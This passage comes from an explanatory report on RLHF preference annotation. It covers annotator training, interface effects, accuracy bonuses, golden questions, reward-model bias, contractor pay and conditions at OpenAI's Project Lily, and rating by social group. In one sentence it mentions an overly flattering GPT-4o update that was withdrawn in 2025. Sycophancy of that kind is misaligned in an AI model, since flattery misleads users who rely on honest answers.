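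Sessions with training took about twice as long as those without, so at $15 an hour the researchers paid $7.50 for them instead of $3.75. Commercial projects do not always pay for training time. The experiment also did not test how long the effects of training last. Participants judged the routes straight after it, whereas a professional annotator may work on a project for weeks.

### Influences that remain when everyone knows the rule

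Annotators usually know they are training an AI, and this can change their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, studied the effect with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would face in a later session, and told a control group of 103 nothing about training. The first group rejected more offers of $1 to $3 out of $10, even though this could cost them part of a small bonus. In a second experiment, with 335 participants, the effect appeared even among those who knew that only other people would face the AI.

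In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), Treiman, Ho and Kool reported five experiments and found that people who had trained an AI kept up their new behaviour in a later session, after learning that their responses would no longer train anything. Their reasons are unclear. The researchers had not asked participants about their motives, according to their university's article *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (WashU, 2024), and Kool thought that some might simply have been following a natural urge to reject unfair offers. The same researchers' later study, *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025), supports his explanation. Participants could earn more, both immediately and later, by teaching the AI to accept low offers, but they rejected those offers anyway, which suggests that they relied more on intuition than calculation.

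If something similar happens when annotators judge chatbot answers, comparing annotators will not reveal it, because they all know what the labels are for. A developer who wants to know how people think an AI should behave may welcome the shift, but it would distort an estimate of which answers users will like. The evidence comes from one bargaining game played for cents, so the size of any effect on preference data is unknown.

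Screen layout also affects how people label. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had 917 annotators mark hate speech and offensive language in 3,000 tweets. The researchers gave everyone the same definitions and examples but randomly assigned each person to one of five layouts. When both questions appeared on one screen, annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive. Splitting the questions across screens raised both figures, to as much as 33.5% and 59.0%, depending on the order. Unlike those in the driving experiments, the statistical tests here accounted for each person supplying many labels.

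The difference in labels partly carried over to the models that Kern and colleagues trained on them. The model trained on one-screen labels detected offensive language least accurately, scoring 77.2% on labels pooled from all five layouts, while the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. Nobody can say which layout produced the right labels, because there is no independent standard for offensiveness. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice, since it needs the fewest clicks. A project that uses only that layout could not detect its effect.

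*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes related experiments, reports that annotators also became slightly less likely to mark tweets as hateful or offensive as they worked through a batch. They judged a tweet less hateful if it followed a more hateful one. Randomising the order stops such effects from falling repeatedly on the same items, but a developer has to suspect the effects first. Beck also found that annotators were less likely to correct a suggested label when they had to supply the right value, so someone who knows a rule may still avoid the extra work of applying it.

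### From routes to written answers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the difference between the two rules in the driving game largely disappears when annotators judge a single answer, as they usually do in preference data for chatbots. The difference would matter if annotators compared unfinished stretches of a longer task. For example, one AI agent might have written more working code so far, while another had laid better foundations for the rest. The researchers expect their methods to be most useful for such tasks.

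Developers could use the same teaching method for other rules, such as counting factual errors and ignoring length, with worked examples and practice with feedback. The correct feedback in the game followed from a known scoring rule, but for written answers it has to come from the designers' own judgement, so training also passes on their mistakes.

Annotators cannot be relied on to resist a bad rule. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked participants in the original training experiment how often they agreed with what they had learned, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those taught regret averaged 6.3 and those taught total reward averaged 4.2, but both groups' choices matched the rule they were taught about 75% of the time.

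This raises the objection that training creates the preferences that RLHF is supposed to discover. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. This defence is reasonable in the game. A participant trained in total reward may pick route B while still wanting the van to reach the goal, and an algorithm that assumes the same rule will not treat the choice as approval of the detour. The algorithm can learn from other pairs that the goal is worth far more than a coin.

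The defence is weaker for written answers, where nobody has agreed beforehand how to score them. If a developer trains annotators to ignore warmth, no algorithm can recover from their labels whether they value it. In effect, the developer has decided that warmth doesn't matter. This may be a sensible decision, and on Coyne's extension view it is the developer's to make, but it does more than change how annotators express themselves.

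Annotators who know a rule may still lack the facts needed to apply it. An annotator who has learned to choose the more accurate answer cannot tell which of two drug doses is right without medical knowledge or time to look it up. Showing a verified reference answer beside each pair might help, much as displaying the regret figures helped in the game, but the developer would need to have that answer already.

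## Bonuses and test questions as incentives for careful rating

Annotators who know the rule and have the facts may still not apply them, because reading two long answers properly takes time. When pay is per item, a rating made in ten seconds pays as much as one made in five minutes. Bonuses for accuracy should give annotators a reason to take more care. Researchers tested such bonuses on crowdwork platforms years before developers needed preference data on a large scale, but they used tasks whose answers they could check.

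### Pay and quality where the answers are known

In 2009, Mason and Watts varied the fixed sum they paid Mechanical Turk workers for each task. According to *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (Yin, Chen and Sun, 2013), better-paid workers completed more tasks but did them no better. In a survey afterwards, workers at every pay rate said fair pay would be somewhat more than they had received, so the better-paid workers may have felt no better rewarded than the rest.

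Yin and colleagues offered workers a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents, on top of one cent in base pay, for either clicking alternating buttons quickly or finding five differences between two pictures. The size of the bonus had no detectable effect on quality or effort, but changing it between tasks did. People generally did better on a second task if its bonus was larger than the first, and worse if it was much smaller. Since everyone could earn some bonus, the experiment could not show whether a bonus is better than none.

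In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) paid workers 50 cents to proofread an article in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Workers who could earn an extra dollar by finding 75% of the mistakes that other workers found spotted 1.3 more mistakes on average than workers with no bonus. A five-cent bonus made little difference. Workers offered a dollar for finding 100% of the mistakes did not clearly find more than workers with no bonus, perhaps because some gave up.

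Workers given an unconditional extra dollar also found 1.3 more mistakes, which seems to contradict Mason and Watts. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers feared having poor work rejected, and tried harder when they had more to lose. In support of this, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes when the researchers promised to pay anyone who found at least one. The conditional bonus was still better value, costing a total of 97 cents per worker instead of $1.50.

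The researchers then tried the same bonus on other tasks:

| Task | Did people who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found |
| Judging whether two images are identical | Yes, by 0.17 correct answers per minute | Better than every other payment tried |
| Copying out handwriting | No clear link | No clear effect |
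| Transcribing heavily accented speech | No clear link | No clear effect at any of three thresholds |

The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers without a bonus already got 95% of the words right. Those transcribing speech got only 75% right, but they seem to have reached the limit of their ability. Ho and colleagues conclude that a bonus helps only where extra effort produces better work, and they recommend a small pilot to see whether people who spend longer on the task do it better.

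Preference labelling probably includes both sorts of work. Careful reading should help an annotator notice that an answer ignores half the question, much as it helps a proofreader. Choosing between two drug doses without medical knowledge is more like transcribing an unfamiliar accent. A developer could use a pilot to tell these cases apart, but only with a measure of quality to compare with the time spent. According to *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, all the earlier studies that found benefits from pay used work that researchers could check against objective criteria.

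### Measuring care without a correct answer

*How Humans Help LLMs* offers a simple model of an annotator's effort. The annotator treats each item carefully with probability η (the Greek letter eta) and otherwise tosses a coin. If a share p of careful people would choose answer A, this annotator chooses A with probability

½ + η(p − ½)

An η of 1 means full care, and an η of 0 means random clicking. The annotators in the egg example, who tossed a coin four times in five, had an η of 0.2.

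The company wants to know η but sees only the choices. Careful annotators can legitimately prefer different answers, so the company can't simply count mistakes, as it could if they were labelling photographs of cats and dogs. If 60% of careful annotators prefer A, the other 40% will pick B, so a single choice of B doesn't show whether the annotator read the answers. The company can't infer η from the quality of the trained model either, because developers pool each annotator's labels with those of many others and often with labels from AI systems.

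The usual solution is to have an expert judge some of the same items and count the matches. This works poorly when opinions are divided. Suppose that 80% of careful people prefer A in every pair, and that the expert also picks A 80% of the time. A fully careful annotator matches the expert 68% of the time, since both pick A in 64% of cases and both pick B in 4%. Someone who is careful on 80% of items and guesses at random on the rest matches 64% of the time, a difference that is hard to distinguish from luck.

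The researchers propose a self-consistency check instead. The company slips some items in twice and counts how often the annotator repeats the same choice. The annotator's first choice takes the place of an expert's answer, so differences of taste between people no longer matter. A careful annotator may still waver, so their model includes a small probability δ (delta) that the second choice is random.

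A third option is the golden question, a test item with a known answer. If careful annotators always get it right, a mistake proves carelessness, and someone who is careful on 80% of items will get one in ten golden questions wrong on average. The table compares the methods. Its last column shows roughly how many items the company would have to inspect to tell full care from 80% care, with at most a 5% chance of error either way.

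| Check | Matches with full care | Matches with 80% care | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert whose choices vary like everyone else's | 68% | 64% | 1,900 |
| Expert who always picks the more popular answer | 80% | 74% | 530 |
| Repeated items, with δ = 0.02 | 99% | 89% | 60 |
| Golden questions | 100% | 90% | 30 |

*How Humans Help LLMs* reports a similar pattern for preference probabilities taken from real datasets. It calculates the smallest error any expert check could achieve, even if the expert knew exactly how opinion was divided on each item. For three of the four datasets, the expert still had to inspect between 100 and 500 labels per annotator to reach a reasonable error. An annotator might produce 1,000 labels a week, so a weekly check would take up much of the expert's time, and the company might as well hire the expert to do the labelling. The fourth dataset, Skywork, needed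 far fewer inspections because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

Self-consistency checks beat this theoretical limit over a wide range of sample sizes. The advantage was largest on a safety dataset from Peking University, where opinion on most pairs was almost evenly split. But these results are simulations, and no annotators labelled anything twice. The researchers used reward models or existing scores, which in one dataset came from GPT-4, to estimate how opinion was divided, and then chose values for δ.

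Those values may be too favourable. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people favoured the same answer only 68% of the time. If they were all fully careful, δ would be 0.64, and repeated items would be no more informative than the first expert in the table. If they were sometimes careless, δ would be lower, but the check cannot separate the two explanations because it measures only the product η(1 − δ). A careful person who is torn between two good answers looks the same as a decisive person who sometimes clicks at random.

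The model also uses the same δ for all pairs, although people probably waver most when the answers are close. Those are also the pairs on which expert checks work worst and the company most needs an alternative.

Paying bonuses for consistency would also reward some careless rating. Annotators in a hurry don't have to choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer answer can judge a pair in two seconds and will give the same verdict on every repeat, which earns a perfect consistency score. Swapping the positions of the two answers would expose someone who always clicks on the left, but not someone who always picks the longer answer.

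### Golden questions chosen by a reward model

Much the same team studied golden questions in a follow-up, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025). They argue that a good golden question has an answer on which careful people agree, and looks like any other item. If annotators can recognise the test items, they can put effort into those alone. A company also needs from a few tens to a hundred golden questions, because annotators can learn to recognise a small set and warn one another.

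Liu and colleagues find such questions in preference data by using an existing reward model to estimate the probability that people would prefer one answer to the other. The items with estimates furthest from 50% become candidates. On most of six preference datasets, the reward model agreed with the recorded label more than 90% of the time for the tenth of items with the most extreme estimates. The researchers suggest that human experts then pick the final set from the candidates.

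They tried the method with 90 annotators on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each annotator judged which of two answers was safer in nine pairs, two of which were tests. For half the annotators, the tests were golden questions that the reward model had helped select. The other half saw the same two pairs with an added sentence that identified the item as an attention check and said which answer to select, a common device in surveys. The researchers then compared how well annotators who passed and those who failed did on the other seven pairs, using the dataset's existing labels as the correct answers.

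| Type of test | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed attention checks | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Golden questions separated the better annotators from the worse ones only slightly more clearly. With seven pairs to judge, one mistake lowers an annotator's score by 14 points, so the four-point difference between the gaps is less than a third of a mistake per person. The instructed checks were also somewhat odd. One required annotators to select an answer that explained how to humiliate a former partner on social media, although their task was to choose the safer answer, so a careful person might have refused.

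The researchers also chose the seven ordinary pairs for their clear answers, so the experiment does not show whether people who pass golden questions label close pairs better.

The experiment by Liu and colleagues also doesn't show whether bonuses improve labels. They offered every annotator the same bonus, worth half the base payment, for answering both test items correctly. To measure its effect, they would have needed a randomly chosen group with no bonus. Neither this experiment nor the earlier ones on crowdwork show how much paying for accuracy improves preference labels.

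### Paying for care when only some items are inspected

Both papers by this team also model the payment mathematically. Careful rating takes effort, and each further improvement takes more than the last. The company benefits from better labels but has to pay for them. If it could observe η directly, it would specify the level of care it wanted and pay just enough to make the job worth taking. In practice, it inspects n items and pays according to the result, which depends partly on luck because a careless annotator may guess well and a careful one may have a bad run.

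Most people dislike having their income depend on luck, so the company must either pay annotators extra for the risk or settle for less care. Either way, it does worse than it would if it could observe annotators perfectly, and the difference is its shortfall. If annotators were indifferent to risk, the company could avoid the shortfall by inspecting a single item and attaching a large enough bonus to it.

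*How Humans Help LLMs* derives how quickly the shortfall shrinks as the company inspects more items. The symbol Θ means that, for large n, the shortfall is within a constant factor of the expression in brackets.

| Payment | Shortfall | What remains of it when n rises from 100 to 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay plus a bonus for passing a set mark | Θ(1/√(I·n·log n)) | 44% |
| Pay that rises in proportion to measured quality | Θ(1/(I·n)) | 25% |

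The pass-or-fail bonus does worse because annotators adapt to it. If their level of care were fixed well above the pass mark, the chance of failing through bad luck would shrink exponentially with more inspections. But as the test becomes more precise, annotators can relax until they are only just above the mark, where bad luck can still cost them the bonus. Pay in proportion to measured quality has no pass mark, so one unlucky item out of 400 costs the annotator a four-hundredth of the variable pay, and good and bad luck largely cancel out. The researchers also prove that no other payment scheme can make the shortfall shrink faster than 1/(I·n).

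The quantity I is the Fisher information, which measures how much one inspected item reveals about the annotator's level of care:

I = c² / (1 − c²η*²)

Here η* is the level of care the company would choose if it could observe care, and c measures how strongly the chance of a match depends on care. A fully careful annotator matches with probability (1 + c)/2, and one who clicks at random matches with probability ½. For the first expert in the earlier table, c is 0.36, and for repeated items with δ = 0.02, it is 0.98. If the company wants care on 90% of items, I is about 0.14 for the expert and 4.3 for the repeats. One repeated item is then worth about 30 items checked by the expert.

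Because the shortfall depends on I multiplied by n, a company with a better check can inspect far fewer items. A company that pays a bonus for passing a set mark can also gain by switching to proportional pay, at least if it inspects many items. The formulas describe how fast the shortfall shrinks, not how large it is, so a company that inspects only 20 items per annotator cannot use them to tell which scheme is cheaper. Liu and colleagues do credit the pass mark with giving the company clearer control over how carefully annotators choose to work.

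The theory also assumes that annotators weigh the size of a payment against the effort of the work. Yin and colleagues found no sign of this when they raised the bonus from 4 to 32 cents, and in the proofreading experiment, the belief that poor work might go unpaid mattered about as much as an extra dollar. The formulas are therefore not reliable enough to set the exact size of a bonus.

### How extra effort can strengthen a shared bias

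Even a perfect payment scheme would only raise η, which helps only if careful annotators choose well. Consider pairs in which the shorter answer is better, but careful annotators wrongly choose the longer one 60% of the time. By the formula, annotators who are careful on half the items choose the longer answer 55% of the time. Suppose a bonus gets these annotators to rate every item carefully. The table shows the effect on the trained model, using the same formulas and β of 0.1 as in the egg example.

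| Items judged carefully | Longer answer chosen | Majority of 25 annotators wrong | Longer answer's lead in the reward model | Longer answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 50% |
| Half | 55% | 69% | 0.20 points | 88% |
| All | 60% | 85% | 0.41 points | 98% |

The bonus the company paid for better work has made the bias stronger, even though every annotator earned it honestly. No amount of effort can correct the bias, because η multiplies the lean of careful annotators, (p − ½), and so can change the lean's size but not its direction.

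The bonus may still be worthwhile overall. Suppose biased pairs make up a fifth of all pairs, and careful annotators choose the better answer on 80% of the rest. Full care then raises average accuracy from 61% to 72%, even though accuracy on the biased pairs falls from 45% to 40%. A developer who saw only the average would have no reason to suspect that fall.

This conclusion assumes that careless annotators choose at random. If they instead choose long answers because they are skimming, more care would reduce the bias. Suppose annotators pick the longer answer 80% of the time when they skim and 60% when they read properly. If they went from reading half of the comparisons properly to reading all of them, the share of longer answers chosen would fall from 70% to 60%. Skimming may be why Anthropic's annotators often preferred answers with broken web links, which a few seconds of checking would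 have exposed. A developer could find out which account fits by checking whether annotators who fail many golden questions choose the longer answer more often than those who pass most of them. Under either account, more effort would not remove the part of the bias that careful readers share.

A golden question could detect that part if it paired a short answer known to be better with a longer, more impressive one. Careful annotators would fail it 60% of the time, and annotators who click at random only 50%. When careful annotators do worse than chance, either they share a bias or the answer key is wrong, and both are worth investigating.

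The developer would have to look at these questions separately. If ten of 100 golden questions were of this kind and the rest had obvious answers, a fully careful annotator would average 94 correct answers and a half-careful one 72. A bonus based on the total would reward care, as intended, but the bias would remain hidden among a few wrong answers. A bonus based on the ten questions alone would go to random clickers more often than to careful readers, at least until annotators learned what the questions were testing.

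Liu and colleagues' selection method would probably leave out such questions. It selects pairs on which the reward model is nearly certain, and a model that had learned a 60:40 lean towards the longer answer would be uncertain about these questions. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that reward models can exaggerate such a lean, and a model that did so might be confident in the wrong answer. Unless a human expert noticed the mistake, the company would then withhold bonuses from the annotators who had chosen correctly.

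The correct choice on a golden question therefore has to come from a source other than the preferences it is meant to test, such as a verified reference or an expert who has checked both answers in detail. To test for a bias toward length, someone also has to think of pairing a good short answer with a worse long one. If a confounder hasn't been identified, nobody will know which pairs would test for it. A random set of golden questions would reveal it only if the confounder favored the wrong answer in some of them and someone noticed what the raters' mistakes had in common.

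## Pay and working conditions of contract annotators

Bonuses affect how carefully annotators read, but so do hourly pay, deadlines and the quality of the instructions. In September 2026, leaked documents revealed these conditions at OpenAI in unusual detail.

### Project Lily

OpenAI uses hundreds of contract annotators to read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's answers, as Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (2026) for the technology news site 404 Media. Cox saw instruction guides, the rating system, Slack channels and some of the users' prompts, and spoke to a person who works with the prompts.

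For each task, the annotator reads the user's prompt, which may include a whole conversation, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's answers. Some prompts come with a summary of what the user has asked about before. One guide defines an excellent answer as one that understands the user's intent, gives helpful and accurate assistance, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm".

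The written summary records how each annotator understood the request, which ordinary preference data leaves out. If two annotators favour different answers to the person who failed a driving test, OpenAI can check whether they understood the request differently. But the summary won't show what each of them considers "appropriately warm", which the definition leaves to their judgement.

Other rules are more specific. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which summarises 404 Media's reporting, annotators look for "AI-speak", condescension, emojis and sycophancy. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but it may not claim human experience, such as being a chef. OpenAI could write a rule against sycophancy because it already knew about the problem. It had withdrawn an overly flattering GPT-4o update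 in 2025.

Although the guide's definition includes accuracy, annotators on Project Lily only flag obvious mistakes, and other teams probably check the facts. If OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings alone, a polished answer with a subtle error could score as high as a correct one.

One anonymous annotator told 404 Media that the job paid more than $50 an hour, but that the work was "very rote" and the instructions kept changing and often contradicted one another. This is only one account, but higher pay would not solve the problem it describes. A conscientious annotator given two conflicting rules still has to guess which one applies, and a reward model trained on several weeks of ratings would learn a mixture of old and new rules.

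OpenAI told 404 Media that it runs conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter, a model that detects and removes personal information, before annotators see them. It acknowledged that some sensitive details can get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

### Annotators who use AI or choose badly on purpose

A week later, Cox (2026) described a much larger workforce in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. According to one internal document, OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Another contains instructions for reviewers, who check other annotators' work and look for signs of AI use.

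The reviewers are not allowed to use AI, including translation software and the writing aid Grammarly. They are also not allowed to use AI detectors, which the instructions describe as unreliable. They are supposed to judge "the overall pattern, not one clue". Clues include repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. Reviewers are not supposed to tell annotators what made them suspicious, because this would make AI use easier to hide.

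Most of the evidence for dismissals comes from people Cox interviewed anonymously. Two of three contractors working on OpenAI projects said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted to using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Another said reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands, which is too vague to give a rate. Mercor, a vendor that had employed two of the contractors, told 404 Media that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

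Hidden AI use can create a bias that many annotators share. Suppose a chatbot always picks the longer answer to the egg question, while annotators working alone choose the better, shorter answer 70% of the time. If 30% of annotators copy the chatbot's choice, the longer answer gets all of their votes and 30% of the remaining votes, for a total of 51%, which is enough to reverse the result.

The usual checks would probably miss annotators who secretly use a chatbot to judge answers. Annotators who copy the same chatbot agree with one another, and they are likely to repeat their choices and to pass golden questions with obvious answers. Reviewers may notice an AI-written critique, but an annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better and then writes the critique themselves leaves fewer clues. Developers who use AI judges openly know which labels came from the AI and can test it for bias.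 Hidden AI use mixes those labels with human ones, making the chatbot's preferences an unidentified confounder.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose at random or picked the worst answer to sabotage the training. The contractor was unsure how much difference this made, because hundreds of other people were also rating. A simple calculation suggests that isolated saboteurs would make little difference. Suppose careful annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time, and 5% of the workforce reads just as carefully but always votes for the answer they think is worse. The better answer still gets 77% of the votes, and its lead in the reward model falls from 1.39 points to 1.21. Choosing at random would do about half as much damage. Golden questions would also catch both kinds of annotator, since neither would do better than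 chance.

### What annotators earn

The rate of more than $50 an hour on Project Lily is far above what many American data workers report. For *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America (AWU-CWA), and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The sample included content moderators and search-result raters as well as annotators of chatbot answers.

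TechEquity and AWU-CWA, which campaign for workers, recruited participants for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* through social media and worker networks. This may have attracted people with complaints. In the survey's introduction, they told participants that the results would inform policy ideas and support organisations trying to build "worker power". The survey is therefore good evidence that certain conditions exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are across the industry.

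Pay varies even more between countries, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn. The report covers labelling work of all kinds, much of it on images. Remotasks, a subsidiary of Scale AI, paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours. An officer of the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan group that campaigns for better conditions, compared such wages to "modern slavery". Scale AI told AFP that its hourly rates match or exceed the minimum wage wherever it operates, which contradicts the reported pay if both accounts describe the same tasks.

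The commercial job board AITraining.jobs publishes a daily summary of advertised rates, *The AI Training Rate Card*. On 4 December 2026, it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. The table compares its figures with the others.

| Work | Pay | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Project Lily, 2026 | More than $50 an hour | One annotator's account |
| US data work, 2025 | Median of $15 an hour | Survey |
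| A Venezuelan in Colombia working for five platforms, 2025 | 5 to 25 cents a task | Interview |
| Specialist roles at Outlier, a Scale AI subsidiary, 2025 | $30 to $50 an hour | Advertised |
| English-language roles, late 2026 | Medians of $12 to $160 an hour, depending on the platform | Advertised |
| Law, medicine and finance roles open to US residents, late 2026 | Medians of $24 to $300 an hour, depending on the platform | Advertised |

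Annotators' earnings depend on how many hours of work they get and how much of their time is unpaid, as well as on the advertised rate. The survey's respondents reported a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% were paid for this time. Counting waiting time, someone with the median wage and hours would earn about $13.60 an hour if they waited three unpaid hours a week, and $11.76 if they waited eight.

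Higher pay can also change who does the work. For medical and nursing roles, the median advertised rate was $180 an hour at Handshake AI and $37 at Invisible. A company that offers more may be able to hire doctors, who can judge answers that a layperson couldn't, even with a bonus.

### Unpaid training, short deadlines and unclear targets

Training can improve labels only if annotators have time to learn the rules. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 26% of respondents said they received no pay for training, including 56% of independent contractors and 10% of full-time employees. More than half were not paid for the tests they had to take to qualify for jobs. In *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, contractors in several countries reported that training and meetings at Outlier were mostly unpaid.

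The union and TechEquity conclude that 87% of respondents regularly receive tasks for which they lack adequate training. "Regularly" is somewhat overstated, because the 87% includes people who said this happened only about once a month. About 46% said it happened at least several times a week. One annotator estimated that poor instructions caused three-quarters of all unusable work, but did not explain how they arrived at that figure.

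Deadlines can give annotators a reason to skim. Of the 69% of respondents whose employers set estimated times for tasks, more than half said these were often too short to do the task accurately. An annotator at the vendor Telus described having five minutes to review a video that might last three hours, with no pay for any extra time. At $15 an hour, a five-minute task pays $1.25, so an annotator who takes ten minutes to do it properly earns $7.50 an hour. A former annotator said some Outlier tasks expired after a time limit and then paid nothing.

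Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes a newspaper interview with an annotator who worked on Google's Gemini models. Her time limit fell from 30 to 15 minutes per task, although she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words or more. If annotators who skim tend to choose the answer that looks more thorough, such limits could strengthen the bias towards longer answers. A developer could test this without knowing which answers were correct, by randomly giving some annotators more time and comparing their choices with those of the other annotators.

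Annotators also struggle to find out what counts as good work. Only 14% of the survey's respondents said their employer's measures for assessing them were completely clear. A former Outlier annotator with business expertise said that a reviewer without it had marked down their work. Managers often preferred annotators to raise their average by completing more tasks instead of appealing. As with HelpSteer2's filtering, a company that removes annotators for low agreement could lose the ones who know the subject best.

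Companies may also expect less expertise from annotators. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage annotators to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. An annotator could then give a high rating to a well-written medical answer without being able to check its central claim.

### The rater state hypothesis

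Strain might affect what annotators prefer as well as how carefully they read. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that distressing material and stressful conditions could shift many annotators' choices in the same direction. Nobody yet has direct evidence that this has affected preference data. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing chatbot answers.

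The proposed mechanism draws on research suggesting that people use their own feelings as information when they judge something. For example, if a user writes that their partner has left them, one answer might offer comfort throughout, while another sympathises briefly and then suggests calling a friend. According to the hypothesis, annotators under prolonged strain would choose the first answer more often than they would when calmer, because it offers the emotional support they need themselves. The strain could come from the preference task, if many prompts concern abuse or self-harm, or it could carry over from safety labelling for the same vendor.

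The effect on the labels depends on how many judgements annotators make under strain and how much it changes them:

observed preference = p₀ + f·δ

Here p₀ is the share of annotators who would choose the comforting answer when not under strain, f is the share of judgements made under strain, and δ is how much strain changes the chance of choosing that answer. If annotators would otherwise be evenly divided, a fifth of judgements are made under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, then the observed preference for that answer rises from 50% to 53%.

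Checking how often annotators agree would not reveal this shift, because it would raise the agreement rate between two randomly chosen annotators only from 50% to 50.2%. But with the formulas and β of 0.1 from the egg example, a model that gave the two answers equally often before training would give the comforting one 77% of the time afterward. These numbers only illustrate the mechanism, since nobody has measured f or δ. Testing the reward model on extra labels from the same annotators would not reveal the shift either, because those labels would also contain it.

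Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure, because correlated judgements provide less evidence than independent ones. If 1,000 annotators worked in groups of 200, and the correlation between judgements within each group was 0.1, their labels would be only as informative as those of about 48 independent annotators, by a standard formula from survey statistics. The correlation doesn't make the average shift any larger.

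The hypothesis leads to five predictions. The most direct is that annotators should increasingly prefer validating answers as their exposure to distressing content grows. Only the companies and their vendors have the records to test this, and they would have to rule out changes in the tasks themselves. The other predictions concern trained models:

- Signs of the bias should be strongest in answers about trauma, loneliness or loss, and weakest in answers to neutral questions.
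- Models whose annotators worked under different conditions should differ most on emotional prompts.
- Affected models should offer more validation relative to advice when a user is distressed.
- When a message might indicate suicidal thoughts, they should be more likely to offer support than a standard refusal.

To look for these signs, the researchers propose giving models 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases, and collecting at least five answers to each. They would measure, for instance, how early an answer validates the user's feelings and how much of it is advice. They plan to pilot these measures on three successive versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available language model.

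The pilot can show whether the measures work, but not whether strain caused any difference. GPT-4o rated some of the comparisons used to train Tulu, so Tulu could have picked up GPT-4o's style without any new influence from human annotators. A company may also have deliberately made its model warm or instructed it to be warm.

Subject to ethical review, researchers could get better evidence by randomly assigning annotators to neutral or stressful conditions and having both groups judge the same pairs of answers. They would need to allow for a shift in either direction, since strain could also make annotators impatient with long reassurance. Beck found that annotators became slightly less likely to mark tweets as hateful as they worked through a batch, which shows that judgements can drift but not that distress causes the drift. Recording working hours, breaks and recent exposure alongside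 each label would at least let developers look for a pattern.

### Fair pay and unbiased labels

Campaigners sometimes combine the case for better conditions with a claim about data quality. The UCLA Anderson Review quotes a letter in which legislators warned that low wages and constant surveillance harm workers and also risk "introducing bias" into AI systems. The harm to workers is a matter of justice and doesn't depend on the claim about bias. A company that requires people to train for a job should pay them for that time, whether or not their labels improve. Mason and Watts found that higher pay produced more work but not better work, which would be an argument for low wages if better labels were the only reason to pay fairly. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* treats data quality as a reason for better conditions in addition to the ethical one.

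Better pay may reduce some kinds of bias but not others. Paying annotators for all the time a task takes would remove one reason to skim, and higher rates may attract people who know enough to spot errors. But like bonuses, neither change would correct a preference that careful, knowledgeable annotators share.

Pay and conditions also affect whose preferences enter the data. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 34% of respondents reported a disability, and some interviewees said that remote, flexible work suited people whose health kept them out of ordinary workplaces. A company that moved the job to an office, or cut its rates until only people in poorer countries applied, would collect judgements from a different group.

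## Training models on ratings from different social groups

Changing who rates answers affects the trained model only if groups judge the same answers differently and training carries that difference into the model. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then trained models on one group's ratings at a time.

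### How the groups' ratings differed

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and gave each one five answers to rate from a pool of 1,761. The prompts all concerned gender, and many were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid. A small open model without safety filtering wrote the answers. It was sometimes told to respond as a certain kind of person, such as an empathetic person or a believer in patriarchy. Participants used a five-point scale, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", to judge whether each answer was toxic, emotionally aware, sensitive and open, helpful, and stereotypically biased. This produced 27,375 ratings.

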